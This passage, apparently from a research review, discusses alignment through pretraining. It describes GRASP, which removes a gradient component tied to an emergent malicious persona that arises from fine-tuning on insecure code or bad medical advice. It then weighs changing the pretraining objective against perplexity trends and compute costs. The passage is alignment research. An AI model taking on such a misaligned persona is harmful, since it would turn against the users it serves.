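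The method, called GRASP, fine-tunes a model once to find this component, discards the fine-tuned model, and fine-tunes again with the component removed from every gradient. Nobody has to label the persona beforehand. On insecure code, it eliminated the measured misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model while keeping 98% of the task performance. On bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold in a much smaller model.

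Sun and Troitskii took nearly the opposite approach, reducing shortcuts by discarding the smallest components. If their method works on familiar shortcuts and GRASP on surprising ones, a developer needs to know which kind is present. A surprising component might be harmless, such as one that reflects a company's unusual house style, so the researchers recommend inspecting the component before removing it.

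A malicious persona might be fairly unsurprising to a model pretrained on many stories about malicious AIs, which would make the persona harder for GRASP to detect. Pretraining on good examples should make the persona more surprising, but a more surprising persona also produces a larger gradient toward it. This may be why Tice and colleagues found that their good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment, though nobody has tested this explanation.

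### Whether the objective is underused

Of these alignment studies, only the one by Korbak and colleagues varied the pretraining objective, and its models were tiny by current standards. Brazilek and Tidmarsh call pretraining-style documents an underused means of instilling values, but that is a claim about data. The objective is clearly underexplored, and there is reason to think changing it could help with alignment, because masked training and latent prediction taught small models things that ordinary next-token prediction on the same data did not.

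Those successes are weaker evidence for changing the objective than they seem. Two changes to the data, stating facts in both orders and copying path nodes to an earlier position, also solved much of both problems. And although masked training corrected the model's behaviour on reversed facts, it apparently did so without teaching the model to use the same knowledge of a fact in both directions. An objective might likewise make a model behave well by teaching it separate habits for separate situations.

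Laboratories also have strong reasons to keep the present objective. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most AI methods as ways to harness what a model learns from predicting a very large body of data. He argues that measuring progress in this prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity, the average next-token loss on a fixed dataset, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*,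 takes the same data as confirmation that pretraining is still improving.

A laboratory that changes the objective may give up some of this progress. In Teoh and colleagues' experiment, multi-token prediction raised perplexity by 4.6%, which adds about 0.045 to the loss. That would be two years of progress at OpenAI's earlier pace and about three and a half months at the current pace, though the models and texts are so different that this only gives a sense of scale. Some alternatives raise perplexity far less, and LightMTP leaves it almost unchanged. But a low loss is no evidence of alignment, since a model also lowers it by accurately predicting toxic comments and insecure code.

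Testing alternative objectives at full size takes a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 hours, and a fair comparison also requires tuning the learning rate and other settings for each objective, as Korbak and colleagues did. Data are easier to change because a developer can add documents near the end of training without changing the code.

Researchers could also test objectives by changing them late in training. At the rate of Tice and colleagues' runs, training on a billion extra tokens would take roughly 36 chip-hours. Researchers could take one of the released models from that work and train separate copies on the same documents about aligned AIs, using ordinary prediction, conditional markers or latent prediction. They could then audit the copies in situations far from those in the documents to see whether any objective made the model less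 dependent on cues. A late change might miss what an objective does over a whole pretraining run, but it would take little compute to find out which objectives deserve a larger test.

Pachocki also proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. This would make progress at different companies easier to track. It could also discourage developers from trying other training objectives, because a model trained to do something besides predict the next token may look less capable on this measure than it is.
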